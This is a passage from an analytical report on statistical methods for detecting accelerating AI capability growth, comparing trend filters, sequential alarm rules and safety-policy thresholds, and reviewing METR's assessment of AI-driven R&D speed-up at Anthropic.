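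The filter penalizes a gradual change in slope as much as an abrupt one of the same total size, so it usually changes the slope at only a few observations. The fitted trend is a series of straight lines joined at kinks. The analyst chooses the penalty weight λ rather than the number of kinks, and a higher λ gives fewer kinks.

The filter would show a smooth acceleration as several small kinks. These would fall on the release dates of particular models, because the filter can change the slope only at an observation. A reader could easily conclude that those models changed the pace of progress. The penalty also shrinks every change in slope toward zero, so the estimated acceleration tends to be too small.

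A related version penalizes changes in the acceleration. The estimated growth rate then rises or falls along straight lines, and starts or stops changing at only a few dates. This is like a bent-cable model without a fixed number of bends, and it suits the question better than the original filter.

The squared penalty favors gradual change and the absolute penalty favors abrupt change, so if the first gives a smooth rise and the second a kink, we can't tell from the fits which occurred. Comparing how well the two fits predict withheld models would be more informative, although their forecasts would probably be as close to each other as those of the hinge and the quadratic.

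### Looking for a positive third derivative

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, looks for acceleration that is itself increasing. He calls this a jolt and defines it as a positive third derivative of capability, C‴(t) > 0. His proposed procedure has four steps:

- Smooth the benchmark scores, for example with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a short polynomial in a moving window.
- Fit a flexible curve, such as a spline or a high-degree polynomial, to the smoothed scores.
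- Differentiate the curve three times.
- Test whether the third derivative stays above zero for a sustained period.

Orban's detector combines the size of peaks, the pattern around them and their duration. Orban tested it only on simulated series and says the hypothesis still needs suitable real data.

| Noise in the simulated series | Share of true jolts detected | Share of other series flagged |
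|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

A detection multiplies the odds of a jolt by 19 at low noise and by 5.7 at high noise. These figures apply only to the kinds of series in the simulation, so they don't show how the detector would perform on the ECI.

A bigger problem is that the definition counts steady doubling as a jolt, because the third derivative of C = e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive when k > 0. Orban uses the same condition to define superexponential growth. He acknowledges that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shorter, but he wrongly says it is necessary. The curve C = 1 + t² has a third derivative of zero, yet its relative growth rate rises between t = 0 and t = 1, so its doubling time shrinks.

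Orban also proposes a unitless version, C‴C/(C′C″). It equals 1 for every exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola, so comparing it with 1 would be more useful than checking whether it is positive. A simpler test for shrinking doubling times is whether the second derivative of log C is positive, which requires one fewer differentiation.

Each differentiation amplifies noise because it divides by the time between observations again. For scores h years apart with independent errors of σ, the standard errors of the simplest estimates are

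growth rate: √2 × σ/h

acceleration: √6 × σ/h²

third derivative: √20 × σ/h³

The table uses σ = 1.5 points. The last column is based on a single polynomial fitted to all 18 records, with the lowest degree that allows the estimate. It assumes that the records are evenly spaced and that the polynomial is correct.

| Quantity | Scores 3 months apart | Scores 6 months apart | All 18 records |
|---|---|---|---|
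| Growth rate (points a year) | 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Acceleration (points a year, each year) | 59 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Third derivative (points per year cubed) | 429 | 54 | 2.8 |

Scores six months apart are enough to detect a growth rate of 14 points a year, but not an acceleration of 2.6, the figure for the reasoning models. If acceleration had climbed from zero to 5 over the record, the third derivative would be about 1.5, about half its standard error even in the last column.

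Smoothing the data first doesn't solve this problem. A Savitzky–Golay filter needs evenly spaced data and at least five points per window to estimate a third derivative with any smoothing. Since early 2024, the median record has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Five scores at that spacing cover 28 weeks, and the third derivative estimated from them would have a standard error of about 980. Smoothing also spreads each error over neighboring dates, so a later significance test that treats the smoothed points as independent will detect too many jolts.

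### How well these methods suit benchmark scores

Researchers developed most of these methods for series with far more observations than the ECI frontier has. Three other features of the data affect the results: the scores share errors, the frontier is a running maximum, and the scores change over time.

Errors shared by models from the same period can bend the estimated trend. If recent scores are all too high because Epoch overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, a smoother will show a gradual acceleration. Adding more models from the same period hardly helps. If nine scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.5 points when the errors are independent, but 1.1 points when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

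Epoch uses 500 resampled versions of the index for its trend lines, and these offer a partial remedy. An analyst could fit a local regression or a spline to each version and look at the spread of growth rates. The spread would include errors that models share because of which benchmark results happen to be in the data, but not errors from the assumed shape of the score curves.

The running maximum could create a false acceleration if the number of models competing for the record grew, because the best of many noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate. In the September table, six models set a record or came within three points of it in the first half of 2024, and eight did in the first half of 2026. If the competing models were all equally good, the best score would exceed their true score by about 1.27 standard errors with six models and 1.42 with eight.

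The typical standard error fell from about 2 points to 1.5 in the same period, so the expected overestimate fell from about 2.5 points to 2.1. These overestimates are rough upper limits, because the models weren't equally good, but the running maximum seems to have slightly reduced the apparent growth since early 2024, so it probably didn't create the acceleration.

The effect of revisions is harder to quantify. A smoother's estimate for the latest months relies on the newest scores, which have had the least time to be revised. Saving each edition of the data and comparing the growth rates estimated from each one for the same month would show how much the estimates usually change. This would be particularly useful for raising an alarm in real time.

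### Estimating the scale and the trend together

All of the methods so far treat the finished scores as data. An alternative is to put the trend inside the model that produces the scores. The sigmoid equation behind the ECI stays the same, but the capability of model i becomes

Cᵢ = f(tᵢ) + uᵢ

Here f is the trend, whose growth rate follows a random walk or a Gaussian process, and uᵢ is how far model i is above or below the trend at its release date. The analyst estimates the capabilities, benchmark difficulties, slopes and growth rate together. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data did this with individual tasks instead of benchmarks, but it used fixed trend shapes.

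This approach makes better use of results that differ in how precisely they measure capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, an error of three percentage points changes the estimated capability by 0.6 ECI points when a model scores 50%. At a score of 8%, such as GPT-5 nano's on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's data, the same error changes it by 1.9 points. A joint model automatically gives less weight to the second result. It also includes shared errors in the uncertainty of the growth rate, since uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty affects every AI model tested on it.

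The disadvantage of a joint model is that the trend influences the scores. GPT-4's published score is 126.2, with a standard error of about 2.8, while Epoch's line for older-style models passes through 123.0 on GPT-4's release date. If models typically differ from the trend by only 1.2 points, a joint model would give the trend much more weight than GPT-4's own results and lower GPT-4's score to about 123.5. The frontier would then rise during 2023, and the acceleration in 2024 would shrink.

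If models could differ from the trend by 3 points, GPT-4's score would fall only to about 124.7. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch, so the smaller figure would probably be wrong for it. Assumptions about outliers can therefore affect the estimated acceleration, and a distribution of uᵢ that allows occasional large deviations would be safer. Epoch's present method avoids this problem by keeping release dates out of the scores.

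Joint estimation also can't establish that the ECI is an interval scale, because the trend would still depend on the sigmoid. But it makes the whole fit easier to repeat with other curves.

### Using all models instead of the record-holders

Quantile regression uses every model in the index by fitting a trend that a chosen share of models fall below. For the 90th percentile, a model above the curve costs nine times as much as one the same distance below it:

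cost = 0.9 × distance for models above, 0.1 × distance for models below

Quantile regression at the 90th percentile minimizes a weighted sum of the models' vertical distances from a curve, which leaves about 10% of the models above it. The curve can be a line, a spline or a local regression. Its position depends on many models near the top, so one overestimated score affects it much less than it would affect a running maximum.

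A simple version takes the 90th percentile of the models released in each half-year. The September table contains 213 models released between January 2023 and June 2026, with 23 to 41 in each half-year.

| Half-year | Frontier gain | 90th percentile | Gain in 90th percentile | Gain in fifth-best new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 0 | 118.3 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| January to June 2024 | 3.8 | 127.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
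| July to December 2024 | 12.7 | 135.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| January to June 2025 | 4.8 | 145.6 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| July to December 2025 | 7.6 | 152.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| January to June 2026 | 7.4 | 157.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 |

The burst in late 2024 disappears. The 90th percentile grows quickly from early 2024 until mid-2025 and then more slowly. The fifth-best new model gains about 8 points per half-year on average, with no upward trend. This may be because other companies were still catching up with GPT-4 in 2023, improving quickly while the record did not change. Part of the frontier's acceleration would then come from GPT-4's unusually large lead at the start rather than a change in the pace of the whole field.

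This doesn't show that the pace at the frontier was constant. The group of strong models can grow faster than the frontier while companies catch up, but not indefinitely. The fifth-best new model was 16.5 points below the record in the first half of 2023 and 3.5 points below it in the first half of 2024. The frontier could have accelerated just as the catching up ended, and the group's growth would still have looked steady.

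The quantile also depends on which models Epoch tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch prioritizes frontier models and covers smaller ones less consistently. Including ten more weak models in the first half of 2026 would lower that period's 90th percentile from 157.7 to 156.5. Adding weak models doesn't change the fifth-best model's score, but that score tends to rise when more companies release strong models. Epoch AI also says there is some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models tune them more heavily to benchmarks, which could inflate scores just below the frontier.

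An analyst could reduce these problems by choosing a fixed group of companies and following the best model from each. This would leave fewer models than the full index but more than the record-holders alone. The analyst would also no longer mistake changes in coverage for changes in growth.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it assumes about the growth rate | What it needs | How it can mislead |
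|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year differences | nothing within each half-year | a reliable score near each end | the choice of dates changes the pattern |
| Local linear regression, SiZer | roughly constant within a window | about five or more models per window | invents a rate where there are no models |
| Penalized spline | changes smoothly | enough data to choose the smoothness | turns an abrupt change into a gradual one |
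| Local linear trend model | drifts at random | an estimate of score errors and of how fast the rate drifts | reports a constant rate when the estimated drift is zero |
| Gaussian process on the rate | stays similar over a set length of time | a well-founded length scale | forecasts a return to the average rate |
| ℓ1 trend filtering | constant between a few kinks | evenly spaced data, or an adjusted penalty | turns a gradual change into breaks at release dates |
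| Third-derivative detector | smooth enough to differentiate three times | long, dense, precise series | mistakes noise or a plain exponential for a jolt |
| Joint model of scale and trend | depends on the trend inside it | results on individual benchmarks or tasks | pulls unusual models toward the trend |
| Upper-quantile trend | depends on the curve fitted to the quantile | consistent coverage of all models | mistakes catching up or new coverage for progress |

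## Noticing a gradual acceleration while it is happening

The methods described so far analyze past records. A company or government that wants to respond to an acceleration has to notice it while it is happening, using the few scores published by then. It risks raising a false alarm or detecting a real acceleration too late. With the same data, any rule that reduces one of these errors increases the other.

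### A simulated test of a simple alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a sudden acceleration. In their example settings, 600 simulated models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, with random noise. The 30 benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. The simulation scores each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and drops any score below 5% or above 95%.

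The detection method uses only the remaining benchmark scores. It estimates every model's capability with the equation behind the ECI, fits a hinge to the frontier and divides the later slope by the earlier one. An acceleration counts as detected if this ratio is above a threshold.

A sudden doubling showed up within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

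Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon it was detected. An eightfold acceleration diverges from the old trend seven times as fast as a twofold one, so a rule that responded mainly to real change should detect it much sooner. The quick detections may therefore be partly due to noise.

In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm with a 38% false positive rate would multiply the odds of acceleration by only 2.6, raising a 10% probability to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging periods for further investigation.

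The rate is high because the method searches for the best breakpoint and then divides one uncertain slope by another. Soon after a suspected break, the later slope depends on very few models, so its standard error can be more than half the slope.

The threshold can also cause misses. On real data, the method found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold acceleration that fell just short of the threshold of two. With a threshold of 1.9, the same result would have been a detection. Even accurate estimates of a true doubling would fall below two about half the time.

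### How much longer a gradual doubling takes to notice

Every acceleration in those simulations was sudden. A gradual one takes longer to notice because it moves away from the old trend slowly at first. Suppose the growth rate doubles from b to 2b. After t years, the frontier is ahead of the old trend by

sudden doubling: b × t

doubling spread evenly over D years: b × t² / (2D), as long as t is no more than D

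If an alarm goes off d years after the growth rate suddenly doubles, it takes √(2Dd) years to go off when the doubling is spread evenly over D years, because progress takes that long to get equally far ahead of the old trend. For example, an alarm that takes three months to detect a sudden doubling takes about 8.5 months to detect one spread over a year.

| Time over which growth doubles | Time until the alarm | Growth rate at the alarm |
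|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 months | 2.0 times the old rate |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.0 times |
| 1 year | 8.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 years | 17 months | 1.4 times |

The longer wait matters less than its length suggests because, at an old rate of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier is 3.5 points ahead of trend in every row when the alarm goes off. In the slower cases, the growth rate is also still some way from doubling, which leaves time to respond.

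The bigger problem is that the old trend has to stay reliable for longer, and during that time a small error in it can look like a slow acceleration. If the analyst has underestimated the old growth rate by one point a year, the error adds 0.25 points to the apparent lead after three months and 1.4 points after 17 months, which is 40% of the lead required to trigger the alarm.

### Checking after every release

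An analyst watching for acceleration will want to test for it again whenever a new model comes out, but ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated testing. A test with a 5% false positive rate, repeated on 12 independent sets of data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. When the tests share data, as they would here, the chance rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the analyst never stops testing.

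Statisticians have developed sequential methods for this problem. One of the best known is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. For a capability series, the analyst fits a trend, uses it to forecast each new record, and divides the forecast error by its usual size to get x. The running total is

new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

The analyst raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up, and a common choice is half the size of the shift the analyst wants to catch. Because the total can't go below zero, a long quiet period doesn't hide a later change. A few large errors or a long run of modest errors in the same direction can set off the alarm.

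The limit h determines how often false alarms occur. With k at 0.5, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm once every 39 records or so on average, and a limit of 4 gives one about every 340. The frontier has lately produced about seven records a year, so a false alarm would occur on average every six years or slightly less with a limit of 2, and almost every 50 years with a limit of 4.

Chu, Stinchcombe and White took a different approach in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996). The analyst sets aside an initial stretch of data in which the trend is assumed to have been stable, then compares each later observation with it. Their tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. One way to do this is to add up all the standardized errors since the start of the record and compare the sum with a boundary that rises over time. With n records in total,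 m of them from the initial stretch, a boundary with a 5% chance of any false alarm is

√(n × (7.78 + ln(n/m)))

This is an approximation for large m, so it is only a rough guide when the initial stretch has a dozen records.

E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in 2022, work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each bet is fair or unfavorable to the analyst if the claim is true, so the analyst can't expect to make money from noise. After each record, the analyst puts in one new dollar and stakes everything won so far:

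new total = (old total + 1) × payoff of the latest bet

If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 40, false alarms are at least 40 records apart on average. This guarantee holds even for small samples, as long as the assumptions behind the bets are true. One such assumption is that a steady trend doesn't produce large positive errors more often than the analyst allowed for.

The table applies these rules to a growth rate that doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year. It assumes seven evenly spaced records a year, a usual error of 1.5 points and an accurate baseline. All totals start at zero when the change begins, and the calculation adds no random errors. The e-detector uses the betting factor e^(x − 0.5), which suits an error of about one standard deviation.

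| Rule | False alarms | Sudden doubling | Doubling over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit 2 | about one in 39 records | 2nd record (3 months) | 5th record (9 months) |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | about one in 340 records | 3rd record (5 months) | 6th record (10 months) |
| E-detector, limit 40 | at most one in 40 records on average | 3rd record (5 months) | 5th record (9 months) |
| Rising boundary, 13 initial records | 5% chance of ever raising one | 4th record (7 months) | 7th record (12 months) |

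The gradual doubling takes three to five months longer to detect than the abrupt one under every rule. A stricter limit on false alarms adds only a month or two to the delay, so a false-alarm rate as high as the slope-ratio method's would be hard to justify.

### Which rules suit a slow drift

A standard CUSUM discards much of the early evidence of a slow drift. In the example, the allowance equals 0.75 points, and a doubling spread over a year takes about four months to exceed that. A smaller allowance would keep the early errors, but the limit would have to rise to avoid extra false alarms.

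The rising-boundary method sums every error since monitoring began, so it suits a drift that starts soon afterwards. It is slower to detect a drift that starts years later, because by then the boundary is higher and the sum contains a lot of old noise. An e-detector is the most adaptable of the three, because the analyst can bet that errors will grow over time instead of staying at one level, and can split the stake across several possible speeds of drift.

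The choice of baseline probably matters more than the choice of rule. Refitting the trend whenever a new score arrives, as many analysts would naturally do, builds a slow acceleration into the baseline. Suppose growth rises steadily from 14 to 28 points a year over four years, and the analyst forecasts three months ahead from a line through the latest year of scores. Each forecast will be too low by about 0.8 points, and the CUSUM's allowance almost cancels an error of that size. If the analyst instead keeps the line from before the change, the error grows to 1.8 points after one year and 7 after two.

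A fixed baseline is also difficult to use, because Epoch keeps re-estimating the scores. According to Globaia, the ECI frontier had reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 by November 2026. Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted to the September scores, gives about 168 for November. If the usual error is 1.5 points, this six-point surprise takes a CUSUM from zero to 3.5 at once, which is above the alarm limit of 2 but below the limit of 4. Epoch's forecast range for January implies a usual error closer to 3 points, in which case the CUSUM rises only to 1.5 and neither alarm goes off.

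Some of the six points may not be a surprise. The same edition scores GPT-4 at 122, about four points lower than in September, so the scale has moved. An analyst would have to refit the old trend to the new scores, using only models from before the monitoring began, and then compare Fable 5.2 with that trend.

### Acceleration thresholds in safety policies

Some AI safety policies now depend on measurements like these. AI companies publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but each words its thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit.

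For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their method works from expected harm. They treat automated AI research differently, because it doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm but could make many others worse. Their threshold for it depends on the observed rate of AI progress, and the procedure has three steps:

- measure AI progress
- establish a baseline trend
- determine whether a model breaks that trend

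Anterola and colleagues say this threshold covers the language already used by all three major companies they examine. A regulator could also apply it without knowing how a company does its research. But a gradual acceleration might not include any single model that breaks the trend. Ten models in a row could each be slightly above the trend, and a test applied to one model at a time would flag none of them. Adding up their deviations from the trend, as a CUSUM does, would deal with this.

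According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

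A threshold of this kind is slow to register a gradual change. If the growth rate is rising steadily, the average rate over the past year equals the rate six months ago. A company that waited until it had made two years of progress in one year would reach the threshold about six months after its pace had doubled.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

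Ho and colleagues' estimate of 1.95 similarly fell short of their threshold. None of these estimates is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a rule treats the two numbers differently, its outcome depends on measurement error. A range, or a probability that the pace has doubled, would be more useful to anyone who has to act on the result.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

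METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous report. In a May review, METR (2026) argued that the company's survey of how staff use its models gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to detect an acceleration while it is happening. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August to October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

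Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Globaia reports that the company's models gained about 15 points a year on that index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

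A slope of 29 points a year doesn't show whether the pace rose suddenly or gradually. If it jumped to that rate in October 2025, Anthropic was still improving at 29 points a year in October 2026. If it rose steadily from 15 points a year over those twelve months, a straight line through the period would show roughly the average rate, and the pace at the end would have been about 43 points a year, almost three times the old one.

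Outsiders couldn't have seen this acceleration as clearly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had scores for three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Access to internal scores can therefore shorten the detection delay more than any refinement of the statistics.

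Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising too. thezvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9. The set of models changed between these estimates, so their rise over about six weeks may not mean that the acceleration was still under way. Infobae says METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models.

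The estimate also depends heavily on how METR analyzed the scores. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Globaia reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

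METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline affects this ratio in the same way that the flat year after GPT-4 affects Epoch's hinge.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried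 about.

He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its safety policy. The company has an interest in appearing advanced and careful, especially shortly before its shares go on sale. METR's conclusions are more valuable because they are independent, although its researchers had to rely on data that Anthropic chose to share.

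### Why a faster trend doesn't show its cause

Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, but a slope measures the combined effect of everything that changed. Better research tools, more staff, new data, a larger training run and a lucky discovery could each produce the same slope of 29 points a year.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so it could rule that out as the cause of the acceleration. Compute was still growing, which contributes to the slope, but steady growth can't explain why the slope increased. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says they can't explain how long it has lasted.

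METR tentatively estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This leaves Anthropic close to its threshold of a twofold speedup from AI alone, though it could be on either side. If the company is moving at twice its old pace and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8. The AI Futures Project puts that factor at about 1.7, according to Globaia. For AI alone to reach a factor of two, the total speedup would have to be 2.25, which is well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

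The 80% applies only to the latest part of the period. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time. If the growth rate has been constant since October 2025, those other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the overall growth rate also rose during the year, and that the straight line averages over a gradual increase. The redacted evidence might show whether this is right.

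Anthropic's records of who does its AI research and development are consistent with a growing role for AI. In figures that Globaia reproduces, Claude led 1% of this work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work after a high-level request and a person approves the result. The trend had already steepened in October 2025, so Claude's leading role can't have caused the early acceleration, although its help with smaller jobs could have contributed.

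Surveys don't settle the question either. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae says METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain doubles the overall pace if it applies to 55% of the work, but raises it by only 30% if it applies to a quarter. So even if every answer were accurate, the polls would be compatible with most of METR's range.

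The cause of an acceleration affects what happens next. After a one-time gain, such as the first use of a much larger training run, the pace would stay where it is, and progress in 2027 would equal about two years at the old rate. If AI is speeding up research and each improvement makes the next one easier, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, according to Globaia. METR's data are consistent with both explanations, and an alarm based on the slope would have gone off at the same time in either case.
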